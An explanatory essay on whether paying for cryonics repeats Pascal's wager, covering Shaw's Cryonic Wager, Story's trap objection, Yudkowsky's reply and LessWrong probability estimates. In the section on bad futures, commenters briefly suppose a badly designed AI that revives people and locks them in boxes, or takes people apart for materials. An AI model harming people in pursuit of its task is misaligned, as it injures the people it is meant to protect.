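# Is signing up for cryonics a Pascal's wager? The objection and the rationalist replies

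## Why is signing up for cryonics compared with Pascal's wager?

Cryonics is the preservation of legally dead people at very low temperature in the hope that later technology can return them to conscious life, either by repairing the tissue or through a computer model of the brain. In *Cryonics*, the philosopher Daniel Story (2024) credits the first serious proposal to Robert Ettinger, a physics instructor who published *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1964. Three years later, a psychology professor named James Bedford became the first person to go into storage. By 2022, about 500 people worldwide were in storage, according to the Prindle Institute's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation*, and nobody has revived any of them.

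Supporters of cryonics say that signing up is still a good bet. Critics answer that this repeats Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for believing in God, because it lets an enormous payoff make up for a negligible chance. Some supporters have made the comparison too, and one philosopher based his whole case on it.

### What a member pays for

Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* describes the procedure at Alcor, a large provider in Arizona. A team connects the body to a heart bypass machine, cools it to near freezing and replaces the blood with a clear solution to keep clots from blocking the next fluid. The team then slowly introduces that fluid, a cryoprotectant containing antifreeze. The body travels in dry ice to Scottsdale, where it is stored in a vacuum flask at −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Some members choose to store the whole body, and others only the head or brain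 ("neuropreservation").

The price of cryonics varies widely. In 2008 Alcor charged at least $150,000 for a whole body and $80,000 for neuropreservation, according to David Shaw's *Cryoethics* (2009). The Prindle Institute gives a range of $48,000 to $200,000 for 2022, and Story (2024) puts the cost at $80,000 or more. The payment covers the initial work plus a sum whose interest is meant to fund the storage.

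Most members pay through life insurance, which replaces a large lump sum with modest premiums. LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument over cryonics took place, gives its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's costs as $125 a year for membership of another provider, the Cryonics Institute, and $180 for term life insurance. These figures are old, and term insurance pays out only if the buyer dies within the term, so $180 understates the price of lifelong cover.

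Advocates of cryonics justify paying for preservation by arguing that the person may not be dead in the sense that matters. A stored person is dead by the usual medical criterion, the irreversible loss of brain function, but what counts as irreversible depends on what medicine can reverse. In 1992 Ralph Merkle, whom Shaw quotes at length, proposed a stricter standard, *information-theoretic death*: the loss of the brain structures that encode memory and personality, beyond recovery by any possible technology. He compared the stored person to a computer whose processor has been smashed with an axe. The computer no longer runs, but its disk still holds everything, and a repair would bring it all back.

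Merkle says cryonics can fail in two ways. Dying and freezing may destroy the information, or physically possible repair technologies may prove impossible to build, even after centuries. Shaw adds some less technical ways: the company may go bankrupt, civilisation may collapse, or a future government may forbid revivals. Under the definition, a stopped heart does not settle whether the information is lost, which is enough to make cryonics a bet, but the definition does not show that today's methods save the information.

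### Pascal's wager and the objections to it

Blaise Pascal started from the premise that reason cannot establish whether God exists. Since everyone has to live either as if God exists or as if he doesn't, everyone has to bet, and Pascal compared the stakes.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | Infinite reward | The finite cost of a religious life |
| Bet against God | Misery, or at least no reward | Nothing changes |

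The modern way to compare such rows is by *expected utility*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and gives a one-in-ten chance of a prize worth 100. Its expected utility is 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9, so it is worth buying. If the chance is only one in ten thousand, the expected utility is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, and the ticket is not worth buying. With an infinite prize, the size of the chance no longer matters. Even one trillionth of infinity is infinite, so the believer's row has the higher expected utility at any probability above zero.

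The best-known reply is the *many-gods objection*. Pascal's table includes only one god, but another possible god might punish the very belief that Pascal recommends. Believing then carries a chance of infinite reward and a chance of infinite punishment, and infinity minus infinity has no defined value. Other critics say that a chance this small deserves no weight, or that nobody can believe on command. The philosophers William Lycan and George Schlesinger, who defended the wager, collected seven objections in all, and Shaw tested cryonics against their list.

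### The comparison among friends of cryonics

The passage by Ettinger that Story treats as the source of the standard case for cryonics clearly resembles Pascal's wager, though it doesn't mention Pascal. Ettinger wrote that the frozen will, with bad luck, stay dead, as they would have in the grave, but that if they live again, the prize is "so enormous that even slender odds would be worth embracing".

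There are two arguments for signing up. The first relies on what game theorists call *weak dominance*, where one option is never worse than another and is better in at least one case. If being frozen is never worse than being buried, the size of the possible benefit hardly matters. But this requires that freezing be free, or nearly so, and that no revived person ever wish to have stayed dead (Story attacks the second condition). The other argument accepts that there is a cost and relies on the size of the possible benefit to outweigh it, so it sounds more like Pascal's. Story traces the explicit comparison back to Jean Rostand, also in 1964.

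The comparison with Pascal's wager kept coming up. When the economist Robin Hanson made the case for cryonics in a recorded conversation, Econlib (2008) summarised it as high benefits with a probability of success "greater than zero". That wording closely resembles Pascal's argument, although Hanson's own calculation used a 5 per cent chance. In March 2009, *A Few Cryonics Posts*, on the life-extension site Fight Aging!, noted the similarity and predicted that someone would explain why it was inaccurate. A blogger at Offsetting Behaviour (2010), who had nothing against cryonics but had not signed up, called it a form of the wager with far better odds than heaven, though still "vanishingly slim" ones.

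Shaw took the comparison furthest, with an argument he called the Cryonic Wager. He replaced "God is" with "cryonics works", and the life of religious observance with a payment of $80,000. He wrote that the potential benefits are "virtually infinite", since a revived person might live forever, and that a person who loses the bet will never be around to regret the money. He then went through the objections to Pascal one at a time.

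| Objection to Pascal's wager | Shaw's reply for cryonics |
|---|---|
| People cannot choose their beliefs | Belief is unnecessary; choosing to be frozen is enough |
| The motive is mercenary, and God would not reward it | Nothing depends on the motive |
| The probability is infinitesimal | Enough scientific progress within centuries is plausible, an omnipotent deity much less so |
| If there is no God, the bettor has lived a lie | Cryonics requires no particular way of life |
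| The bettor must give up sin | Members can be as bad as they like if they can afford the fees |
| True faith may require martyrdom | Cryonics does not |
| There are many possible gods | Members may believe in any of them |

Most of these replies are fair, except those about probability and the many-gods objection. For example, signing up for cryonics takes a signature and an insurance premium, whereas Pascal wants people to remake their beliefs and their lives.

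Shaw allows that the objection from probability might also apply to cryonics, and replies that revival is not so improbable. But he also says that someone who thinks revival *less* likely than God's existence could rationally sign up. If so, the first reply was unnecessary, and the argument depends on the "virtually infinite" benefit. A very long life is still finite, though, and if the probability of revival is low enough, a finite benefit doesn't justify spending $80,000.

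Shaw's reply takes the many-gods objection too literally. The objection is that the table leaves out possible outcomes, and the theological ones are only an example. Shaw mentions one himself: if God exists, freezing might keep a person out of heaven. He calls this a very slim risk and one worth taking, partly because some people would prefer a long life on earth to heaven. But a critic can ask why a slim chance of losing heaven counts for so little when a slim chance of revival counts for so much. The natural answer is that revival is much more likely, but then the argument depends on how probable each outcome is.

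The Prindle Institute's version assigns a score to each outcome. Signing up scores +1 if cryonics works and −0.5 if it does not (dead, and the money wasted). Declining scores −1 if cryonics works, for the missed chance, and 0 otherwise. The article adds up each row, gets +0.5 against −1, and concludes that cryonics is the better bet. Adding the scores this way treats success and failure as equally likely. Because the scores are finite, a very small chance of success does not justify signing up, as it would in Pascal's wager. If *p* is the probability that cryonics works, signing up is worth *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) and declining is worth −*p*, so signing up is better only if *p* is above one in five. But the table counts revival twice, once as a gain to those who sign up and once as a loss to those who don't. If the missed chance scores 0 instead, the threshold rises to one in three.

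### Three different charges

People who say "that's just Pascal's wager" may mean quite different things, and a reply to one of them can leave the others standing.

Critics who make the comparison often mean that the huge payoff distracts attention from a tiny probability. In Freethought Blogs' *How to live forever* (2015), the biologist PZ Myers mocked cryonics as a "transhumanist technofetishist version of Pascal's Wager". He suggested that spinning around three times while reciting the Lord's Prayer backwards might also get you to the future: "A tiny chance is better than no chance, right?" This is quite effective against people who defend cryonics by saying its chance of success is greater than zero, since the same is true of almost any ritual. It doesn't work against someone who claims a chance of one in twenty and offers reasons. Against them, Myers needs his other argument, that the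 procedure preserves a person no better than Egyptian embalming did. That argument is about brains and chemistry and doesn't depend on the comparison with Pascal.

On 25 October 2024, a LessWrong user called KvmanThinking raised the same suspicion, asking whether cryonics is a "Pascal's mugging", a version of the wager with finite stakes. The forum's *Cryonics* index now lists the question with a note from its author: "i no longer endorse this post".

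Another complaint is that the table leaves out the bad outcomes. The LessWrong user Timwi wrote *Cryonics and Pascal's wager* after a February 2011 meet-up in Cambridge, where others had defended cryonics by asking, in effect, "what have you got to lose?" Timwi pointed out that Pascal's argument has the same form and ignores the possibility of a god who rewards only sceptical atheists. The case for cryonics likewise assumes that anyone who wakes up will wake up somewhere pleasant, when they might instead wake as a slave with no opportunity for suicide. This is a secular form of the many-gods objection. It does not depend on revival being unlikely, and if anything it gets stronger as revival becomes more likely, because people have to be revived before anyone can enslave them. How much it weakens the case depends on how the chance and badness of such futures compare with the chance and value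 of good ones, which Timwi did not try to estimate.

The remaining objection is to the method: someone can accept the odds and the list of outcomes but deny that multiplying them is a reliable guide when the prize is vast and the chance small. This view is usually attributed to the economist Tyler Cowen, though the evidence for that is rather thin. Cowen and Hanson, who were colleagues, recorded a debate for the video site Bloggingheads, and Econlib (2009) recommended it to readers that March. The debate prompted Yudkowsky (2009) to reply, in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, that a large payoff alone does not make an argument Pascalian. In the comments, Carl Shulman wrote, paraphrasing rather than quoting Cowen, that Cowen "did explicitly say" that decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, does not apply well to Pascalian cases.

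Cowen had made a different argument in writing a few months earlier. In Marginal Revolution's *The best sentence I read yesterday* (2008), he argued that attention is scarce and that people with the luxury of big thoughts should spend them on helping others. He also wondered what probability of future torture would make it better to stay dead, and remarked that in an infinite universe his near-copies already enjoy a kind of collective immortality "in expected value terms". The first point is about opportunity cost, the second is close to Timwi's worry, and the third uses expected value, which Cowen is supposed to distrust, so none of them rejects decision theory. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Tyler on Cryonics* that he could respect people who reject cryonics because they think it too unlikely to work, but found most other reactions bizarre. He asked whether Cowen, if he had to flee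 for his life to a distant country with only a small chance of success, would give himself up because other Cowens might exist elsewhere.

A participant in the Cambridge meet-up objected to the method more directly. This person was not moved by small probabilities of enormous outcomes, even when the expected value exceeded the cost, because one can "play the figures like a guitar" and get any answer. That is a sensible worry about invented numbers. But another commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that people who dislike Pascal's conclusion tend to seize on some rule against expected-value reasoning, then apply it to decisions where it does harm.

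One way to tell a Pascalian argument from an ordinary long shot is to ask whether its advice would still hold if the probability of success were a thousand times smaller and the payoff stayed the same. Pascal's advice would hold even after a second such cut, but the case for the ticket with the one-in-ten chance would fail after the first. Similarly, the LessWrong entry *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* argues that any finite version of the wager needs a high enough probability, while Pascal's own does not. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a one-in-a-thousand chance of success makes a project proportionally less promising but doesn't make it a Pascal's wager. The essay leaves the boundary open and suggests that one in ten billion would be reasonably Pascalian.

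The test may require several cuts to the probability, because a cheap bet on a large finite prize can still be worth taking after one. The calculation must include the price of cryonics, since a free bet is worth taking however small the probability. The payoff must also stay fixed. An advocate who answers every cut by adding another million years of life has a Pascalian argument, whatever number they started from. Shaw's version is Pascalian by this standard, at least where he tells people who think revival is less likely than the existence of God that they may still rationally sign up. The Prindle Institute's calculation is not Pascalian, because dividing any of its probabilities by a thousand makes it favour burial.

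## Does a large payoff make the argument Pascalian, and do bad futures cancel it?

Yudkowsky's reply to the comparison grew out of a lunch conversation. He had said that physics might allow a person, or the human species, an infinite future, and that losing it would outweigh all of one's finite mistakes combined. Someone asked whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, he complained that people respond to cryonics the same way "all the time". When an advocate says that cryonics, if it works, could give someone another thousand years of life, the listener brings up Pascal.

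### The size of the payoff

Yudkowsky thinks Pascal's argument fails for two reasons, and the size of the reward is neither of them. One is that the probability of the Christian God is minute, because a hypothesis becomes less probable with every detail it includes. If each detail is as likely to be false as true, twenty details bring the probability down to about one in a million. The other is the many-gods objection: his example is an equally improbable Muslim God who damns people for believing in the Christian one. (A commenter objected that Islam is kinder to Christians than that, but any jealous god would do.)

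Critics of cryonics, according to Yudkowsky, notice the huge payoff, recognise "Pascal's wager", and assume that both defects must be present. He parodied their reasoning in four steps, which go roughly like this:

1. The payoff from cryonics is large.
2. So the argument would work even if the probability were tiny.
3. So the probability is tiny.
4. So there is no point in thinking about it.

The third step is mistaken. Someone might accept a life-saving operation even if it had only one chance in a hundred of working, but that doesn't mean its chance is that low. The second step is also doubtful, because cryonics costs money and a finite payoff cannot justify the cost at every probability.

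Yudkowsky claims that cryonics has a substantial probability of working "purely on merit", before anyone considers the payoff. He argues that revival is possible if the brain stores memories in the way neuroscientists now think, no catastrophe disturbs the cryonics organisations, and technology keeps advancing towards its physical limits. He gives no probability for any of these conditions. His argument shows that a large payoff is not evidence of a small probability, but someone who thinks one of the conditions is very unlikely can accept that and still decline to sign up.

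Pascal himself did not start with a tiny probability. When Yudkowsky later repeated his point in *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, a commenter objected that Pascal had given God's existence a probability of one half. Yudkowsky replied that the wager would make far more sense if that were right. He said people call it a fallacy, rather than a bad estimate, only because Pascal or later writers went on to claim that it would also work at much lower probabilities.

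A commenter on Yudkowsky's post offered a better defence of inferring a small probability from a large payoff than the one Yudkowsky parodied. The commenter suggested that when people hear of an enormous benefit from some costly and implausible plan, they suspect that the speaker is exploiting them or is deluded. Such a speaker will have plenty of persuasive but invalid arguments, so it may be safer to stop listening. This is a sensible rule for dealing with strangers, because swindlers do promise a lot. But it gives only a reason for initial suspicion, and it is much weaker against someone who has looked into how brains store memories and what freezing does to them.

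Anna Salamon was the commenter who warned that people seize on rules against expected-value reasoning. She thought that many people meet Pascal's wager before they have learned to reason well. Escaping it through a false factual claim would do little harm, but people who escape it by adopting a rule about how to reason go on to apply that rule to other decisions. She gave avoiding cryonics as an example of the harm. She did not endorse the wager, and thought there were sound objections to it. Avoiding cryonics is harmful only if cryonics is a good bet, so her example can't show that it is one. Her warning is still useful, because a rule adopted to reject Pascal's wager may also rule out buying insurance or voting in a close election.

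People who give a respectable objection to cryonics may have another reason for refusing. Steve Harris, a physician and long-standing Alcor member, gave an example in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Normal Cryonics* (2010). A cryonics organisation invited the science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl to sign up, and he replied that the chance was not worth the expense. The organisation then offered to preserve him for free, for the publicity. Pohl said he would have to think about it, and after much prodding he admitted that he could not get past what Harris calls the "creep factor". The price was clearly not what was stopping him. This is one second-hand anecdote, though, and an objection can be sound even when the person making it has other motives.

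The commenter "g" thought Yudkowsky was being unfair to people who ask about Pascal. In Yudkowsky's imagined exchange, the advocate mentions a thousand years of life but gives no probability, mentions no downside, and doesn't explain how the value of a life grows with its length, although the nine-hundredth year might well be worth less than the ninetieth. An argument with those gaps resembles Pascal's, and asking about Pascal gives the advocate a chance to fill them. According to g, it would be wrong to say "That is just Pascal's Wager" and refuse to listen, but there is no reason to assume that someone who merely asks has reasoned in the way Yudkowsky describes. So g accused him of a "Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy Fallacy".

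Shulman's remark about Cowen and decision theory was a reply to g. Someone else pointed out that Cowen could not be Yudkowsky's only target, since Yudkowsky said he saw the mistake all the time. g seems to be right about the exchange as Yudkowsky wrote it. That is compatible with Yudkowsky's complaint, which does apply to people who treat the comparison as a refutation.

A LessWrong user suggested in 2021 that cryonics also differs from Pascal's wager, and from Pascal's mugging, in being a single bet. Someone who pays one stranger for a tiny chance of a vast reward has the same reason to pay the next. But a person can commit their brain to only one destination, so a cryonics member cannot be drawn into an endless series of payments for preservation. This limits how much the member can lose, but it does not make the bet a good one.

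### Weighing a bad future against a good one

Yudkowsky's other test is whether an opposite payoff cancels the reward. He acknowledged that a preserved person might wake up in a dystopia and not be allowed to die, but he called such possibilities "exotic" and said they were not probable enough to cancel the good ones. One commenter replied that expected utility depends on both probability and value, so the lower probability of bad futures is not enough to show that they don't cancel the good ones.

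The arithmetic is simple once the payoffs are finite. Let staying dead count as 0. Suppose a good revival has a probability of 10 per cent and is worth +100, while a bad one has a probability of 1 per cent and is worth −1,000. The bad outcome is a tenth as likely and ten times as bad:

0.10 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 − 10 = 0

The two cancel, so paying for preservation leaves the member worse off. Before that cost, the total would be +5 if the bad outcome were only five times as bad, and −10 if it were twenty times as bad.

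Making revival more or less likely does not change whether the good futures outweigh the bad ones, as long as the probabilities of both change in proportion. Raising the payoff by supposing that revived people live for a million years doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for signing up, because a bad future could last that long too. In the thread, Yudkowsky accepted that the two outcomes need not be equally extreme. He said the question was whether the bad future is more extreme by a larger factor than it is less likely, and he thought it was much less likely.

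Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, disagreed about the likelihood and put the odds of being unable to die after revival at about 50 per cent. He argued that societies already try to prevent suicide, and that a future one might do so with total surveillance. A society that can revive the dead has also conquered death, so nobody could count on dying of old age. He imagined such a life going wrong under a dictator whom nobody could overthrow, or under a badly designed AI, instructed to protect human life, that revives people and then locks them in little boxes to save resources.

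The 50 per cent figure estimates the chance that a revived person would be unable to leave, which is harmful only if the person wants to. But Yvain also said that he might enjoy a thousand years and did not want to live forever, so even a world no better or worse than the present one would eventually become a trap for him. He compared being forced to live forever with the chance of a utopia that could keep him occupied, and found the bad outcome "both more probable and more extreme". This is an example of g's point about the value of extra years.

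Another commenter asked how Yvain could know this in advance. The commenter argued that people live a long life one day at a time, and that someone who is healthy and enjoying today will want to live tomorrow too. Yvain granted that he might be wrong. Many very old people had told him they were tired of life, but he did not know how much of that came from boredom and how much from failing bodies.

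A commenter, Vladimir, argued that hostile regimes would gain little from preserved people. A regime that wanted to torture people could create new ones, so it would have no special use for the information in a frozen brain, whereas people in a good future would value bringing back that particular person. If so, preservation helps in good futures and changes little in bad ones. This argument is better at showing that preservation doesn't make the world as a whole worse than at reassuring the member, who is considering their own interests and would much prefer not to be the one tortured. Yvain added that cruelty is seldom a regime's ultimate aim and that its victims are usually whoever happens to be around, which would include preserved people.

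Yudkowsky answered that an AI that goes wrong will usually take people apart for materials rather than hurt them. A commenter pointed out that this did not fully answer the objection. A future that destroys stored bodies leaves cryonics members about where burial would have left them, so it doesn't count for or against signing up. The decision depends on how often preserved people wake up to something terrible compared with something good, and even a large number of futures in which nobody wakes up does not change that ratio.

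He also replied that the same fear would count against staying alive at all. A terrible future could arrive within an ordinary lifetime, yet almost nobody thinks this remote possibility is a reason to stop living. This is a good objection to anyone who rejects cryonics because the risk of a bad future is above zero, but it is weaker against someone who thinks the risk is much greater after revival. People alive today have families, projects and some control over their circumstances, whereas a stored person depends entirely on whoever looks after the body, possibly for centuries. One commenter proposed an institution that would move or destroy stored bodies if the political situation became grim, but conceded that outsiders can infiltrate its board and that its mission can drift.

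### Why preservation is not a free bet

Story first raised what he calls the trap objection in a short essay for the Prindle Institute in May 2022, two weeks after the institute's article on the cryonics wager, and developed it in his 2024 paper. He defines a *Trap Situation* as one in which a person's life has permanently ceased to be worth living and the person is unable to end it. Ettinger had reassured doubters that they could always "climb back into the freezer" if they disliked the future, but a person in a trap can't do that.

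Story thinks people can ignore bad outcomes that no evidence supports, such as the world being a simulation whose makers intend to punish cryonics members with billions of years of agony. He takes other cases more seriously. For example, future researchers might revive someone and study them painfully, because intelligent beings sometimes harm others when it is useful, and a person from the past would be a rare source of knowledge. This is a direct reply to Vladimir, who thought only a good future would have any use for a preserved brain.

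In Story's other main example, a company runs a revived person's mind in a virtual world at 10,000 times normal speed and does not let its profitable residents leave. If the company keeps the world going for 50 years, a resident who finds it unbearably tedious experiences 500,000 years of it. A revived person could also be trapped without malice, since a ban on suicide might be good for most residents of such a world but terrible for someone who came from a very different one.

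Story does not have to estimate how likely any of this is, because he is attacking the weak dominance argument that preservation can never leave anyone worse off. One realistic case in which it does is enough to defeat that argument, even for someone to whom the expense doesn't matter.

An expected utility calculation is harder to defeat, because it can include a trap as a possible loss. Story allows that cryonics "might still be a good risky bet", but says advocates need arguments that traps are relatively unlikely. The kindness of today's cryonics organisations is weak evidence of this, because they may not be in charge when revival becomes possible. By the same standard, a critic who wants to show that cryonics is a bad bet must also address likelihood, which Story doesn't try to do.

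His second objection is about the value of a good revival. Story thinks living in the distant future would probably be a *transformative experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul's term for an experience in which people learn what something is like and their core preferences change. Having a first child is the usual example. Before the birth, parents don't know what parenthood will be like for them, and the goals they would use to judge it may change once they have the child. Story compares a cryonics member to someone in 400 BCE trying to decide whether life in the modern United States would be good for them. It might be, but they could not know enough to be confident of it.

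This makes it harder to enter revival in the table as a large gain, and it gives Yvain less reason to be confident that he would tire of living forever. It has less effect on the worst cases. The person from 400 BCE could not tell whether they would enjoy modern America, but could safely predict that they would not enjoy being tortured there. So the objection weakens hopes of a good future more than fears of a terrible one, although Story does not put it that way.

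He also accepts that someone can rationally choose cryonics to find out what the future is like. A commenter on *Normal Cryonics* gave much the same reason for signing up, saying that there is far more to learn about the universe than one natural lifespan allows. A person with that motive still risks being trapped, but does not need to know beforehand that they will like what they find.

The risk may also differ between members. Shao (2024), in *Cryonics Wager*, agrees that the returns may be negative, since future people will decide both whether to revive someone and how to treat them. Shao argues that cryonics is safer for talented people, for kind people, and for people who hold a weak view of personal identity. A future society might treat the first two groups better. People in the third presumably have less to lose if the revived person is not quite the one who died, but they also have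 less reason to care about being revived. Shao concludes that the people best suited to cryonics may be the least keen on it.

The value of a good outcome also varies from person to person. Alicorn, a LessWrong contributor, wrote in the comments on *Normal Cryonics* that she was trying to persuade her friends to sign up, and that if she failed she wanted to befriend people who had already signed up. Another commenter asked why she could not make new friends after revival. She answered that her friends were not interchangeable, and that waiting would add more conditions to "what's already a long, tenuous chain of ifs". The commenter said he would rather rebuild his social life from nothing than die. She thought they had different preferences, and that neither was mistaken about how to act on them. She eventually signed up, following Yudkowsky's choice of provider.

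## How likely is revival, and how much depends on the number?

Alicorn's "chain of ifs" is also how most people estimate the chance that cryonics will work. They list everything that has to go right, give each step a probability assuming the earlier ones succeeded, and multiply the probabilities. If civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a cryonics organisation has an 80 per cent chance of surviving if civilisation does, the chance that both survive is 64 per cent.

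An early example appeared in the magazine *Cryonics* in 1989. Dale Warren, a chemical engineer, had proposed an equation modelled on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The magazine's version multiplies thirteen probabilities. Steve Harris filled it in twice, getting about one chance in 7 with optimistic figures and about one in 435 with pessimistic ones. The pessimistic result was so low because it multiplied thirteen probabilities, even though none of them was below one in five.

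### Hanson's ten steps and what they are worth

In March 2009, Robin Hanson broke down the chance of revival, which he assumed would mean running a computer model of the person's brain, called an *emulation*. He put the total at above 5 per cent. The table shows his figures, as LessWrong contributor Jeff Kaufman later recorded them, beside those of a critic who replied to Hanson in the comments.

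| Step | Hanson | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation survives and its technology keeps improving | 80% | 99% |
| The organisation and its successors keep the person frozen | 80% | 80% |
| Someone is willing and allowed to pay for revival | 80% | 95% |
| Brain science has workable models of the relevant cells | 50% | 0.1% |
| Freezing preserved the details those models need | 80% | 5% |
| Cheap scanners can capture those details | 80% | 5% |
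| Software can reconnect the brain across slices and fractures | 80% | 10% |
| Cheap computers can run the whole model in real time | 80% | 80% |
| The emulated life is worth living | 80% | 90% |
| The emulation is as worth identifying with as one's own child | 80% | 100% |
| **All ten** | **6.7%** | **0.0000135%** |

The critic described the result as around one in a billion, but the factors multiply to about one in 7.4 million. The critic is at least as hopeful as Hanson on six of the ten steps. They disagree about brains and scanning, and the step about brain models alone accounts for a factor of 500.

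Hanson then asked what a 5 per cent chance is worth. He took someone who earns $50,000 a year and values a year of life at twice that, $100,000. Discounted at 2 per cent a year from the moment of revival, an endless series of such years is worth $100,000 ÷ 0.02, or $5 million. He halved this because the person only half identifies with the future creature, and multiplied by the chance of success:

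$5,000,000 × ½ × 0.05 = $125,000

That was close to the highest price anyone charged for cryonics at the time. The calculation is generous in that it starts discounting only at revival. This is partly defensible, because a stored person does not experience the wait. But also discounting a 100-year wait at 2 per cent would reduce the result to about $17,000.

If success is worth $2.5 million, Alcor's 2008 price of $80,000 for neuropreservation is worth paying when the chance of success is above 3.2 per cent. Kaufman reached almost the same threshold in *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (2011). He would pay at most $10,000 a year for certain revival, and cryonics would cost him about $300 a year, so he needed a chance of at least one in 33.

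### Where the estimates differ

Kaufman's estimate was far below that. He listed 31 ways cryonics could fail, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had been avoided, and got a 1 in 567 chance of success. In December 2012, he and five others answered 24 similar probability questions on a bus back from a LessWrong gathering, each choosing a number before anyone shared theirs. He reported the results in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*.

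Roko, another LessWrong contributor, used only five steps in *Rationality, Cryonics and Pascal's Wager* (2009): civilisation survives (50 per cent), the person is frozen promptly (80 per cent), freezing preserves the right brain structure (75 per cent), the body survives storage (80 per cent), and someone revives the person into a pleasant society (95 per cent). Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.228. A commenter who added two more steps to a similar list got 3/2048. The last column below applies Hanson's $2.5 million to each estimate.

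| Estimate | Chance of success | Value of signing up |
|---|---|---|
| Most optimistic of Kaufman's group, 2012 | 65% (about 1 in 2) | $1,625,000 |
| Roko, 2009 | 22.8% | $570,000 |
| Hanson, 2009 | Above 5% | Above $125,000 |
| Kaufman, 2011 | 1 in 567 | $4,400 |
| Commenter on Roko's post | 3 in 2,048 | $3,700 |
| Kaufman, 2012 | 1 in 1,500 | $1,700 |
| Hanson's critic | 1 in 7.4 million | 34 cents |

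At a price of $80,000, signing up is worthwhile on only the first three of the seven estimates. So Hanson's argument is not Pascalian by the earlier test, because dividing his 5 per cent by a thousand would make the chance worth only $125.

Roko's estimate and the commenter's differ by a factor of about 156, though they don't disagree dramatically on any one step. The commenter gave prompt freezing, survival in storage and revival into a decent society 25 per cent each, which accounts for a factor of 39. The commenter's two extra steps, at 50 per cent each, add a further factor of 4. The other two differences cancel out, because the commenter was more pessimistic about brain structure but more optimistic about civilisation.

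Members of Kaufman's group disagreed most about whether current methods, even when performed perfectly, preserve everything that matters. Their estimates of the chance of failure ranged from zero to Kaufman's 95 per cent. If he had used another member's estimate of 35 per cent, his overall estimate of success would have risen from one in 1,500 to about one in 115, still well below his threshold.

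An estimate also depends on which steps it leaves out. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Ralph Merkle put the chance at 85 per cent or more, but he assumed, among other things, good preservation, the development of nanotechnology and a future that is not a dystopia. These assumptions cover most of what the others were trying to estimate.

### Should a very low estimate be raised?

One reader thought the commenter's estimate of 3/2048 was too low to trust. It can be too high by at most 3/2048, but it could be too low by many times that. If there is a 10 per cent chance that Hanson's 5 per cent is right, and a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is practically zero, then the average, which expected utility depends on, is about 0.5 per cent. That is more than three times the commenter's estimate.

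The commenter accepted the asymmetry but not the conclusion, because each factor was already meant to be an average over the high and low possibilities. The commenter is right that if those averages are unbiased and the uncertainties are independent, their product is the correct average for the whole chain, and raising it would count the same uncertainty twice.

Take two steps whose true chances are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, so that each averages 0.5. If they are independent, the four combinations are equally likely:

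(0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.81) ÷ 4 = 0.25

If one unknown fact makes both chances high or both low, only two combinations remain:

(0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 2 = 0.41

The gap grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten such steps, the average is about 0.1 per cent if the steps are independent and 17 per cent if they are fully correlated.

Kaufman's method can handle correlated steps in principle, because he asked for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones had succeeded. In the correlated example, success at the first step is evidence for the favourable case, so the chance of the second rises from 0.5 to 0.82, and 0.5 × 0.82 is again 0.41. But people have to make that adjustment, and they can easily write down 0.5 twice instead. A commenter on Kaufman's 2011 post warned that treating correlated steps as independent produces big underestimates. Some correlation is likely here, since a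 rich and stable civilisation would be better both at keeping bodies frozen and at building scanners.

Correlation can raise a low estimate only so far, though, because the steps together can be no more probable than the least probable one. Hanson's critic put the chance of workable brain models at one in a thousand, so even perfect correlation among the steps could not make signing up worth more than $2,500.

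Others objected to the number of steps. One commenter noted that if people never give a step more than 99 per cent, their total for a hundred steps cannot exceed 37 per cent. Another called the long list a trick, because an advocate could equally list many separate ways for cryonics to succeed. Kaufman's 2011 list is open to this criticism because it includes four entries labelled only "other". Without them, his estimate rises from one in 567 to about one in 147. But projects do fail in ways that nobody listed, and people who have not thought about the details are often too optimistic. Looking for evidence about particular steps is a better way to address the problem.

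### Would an emulation be the same person?

The economist Bryan Caplan was willing to defer to Hanson on most of the science, but in a 2009 post on Econlib he objected to what Hanson counted as success. Caplan thinks that an emulation would be a mere simulation, not the person who died. When Caplan asked whether Hanson would still be alive if someone made an emulation of him and then shot off his biological head, Hanson replied, "I'd say that I just got smaller."

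Caplan argued in Econlib (2010) that Hanson would be right to sign up if cryonics gave him a 5 per cent chance of ten more healthy years. But if the 5 per cent was the chance of being simulated, and the chance of reviving the flesh-and-blood man was one in a million, Caplan thought cryonics would be an undue burden on Hanson's family. A one-in-a-million chance of Hanson's $2.5 million is worth $2.50.

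A commenter found the gap between those two probabilities bizarre. It implies that a society able to emulate a preserved brain has only one chance in 50,000 of being able to repair it. Carl Shulman had raised a similar point on the earlier post, asking whether one more factor, for rebuilding the brain by methods Caplan accepts, would really make cryonics a bad bet.

On Caplan's view, signing up could fail to be worth the money without any extreme numbers. Someone who counts only biological revival has no reason to halve the $5 million, so a 5 per cent chance is worth $250,000 before multiplying by the chance that biological repair follows. That second chance has to be at least 32 per cent to justify spending $80,000, so an estimate of one in four would be low enough to reject signing up. Caplan's view may also be closer than Hanson's to what most members want. Ben Best, then president of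 the Cryonics Institute, commented that only a small minority of members hoped for uploading and that most wanted their bodies and brains restored.

### Do people who sign up give higher odds?

LessWrong's surveys seemed to show that people's estimates of the odds affect whether they sign up less than one would expect. Scott Alexander noticed in the 2012 survey that about a sixth of the site's veterans had signed up and no newcomers had, yet the veterans gave cryonics lower odds. The pseudonymous writer Gwern examined this pattern in *LessWrong and cryonics*. It appeared again in the 2013 survey, where none of the newcomers, who gave average odds of 21 per cent, had signed up, while 13 per cent of the veterans, who gave average odds of 15 per cent, had done so.

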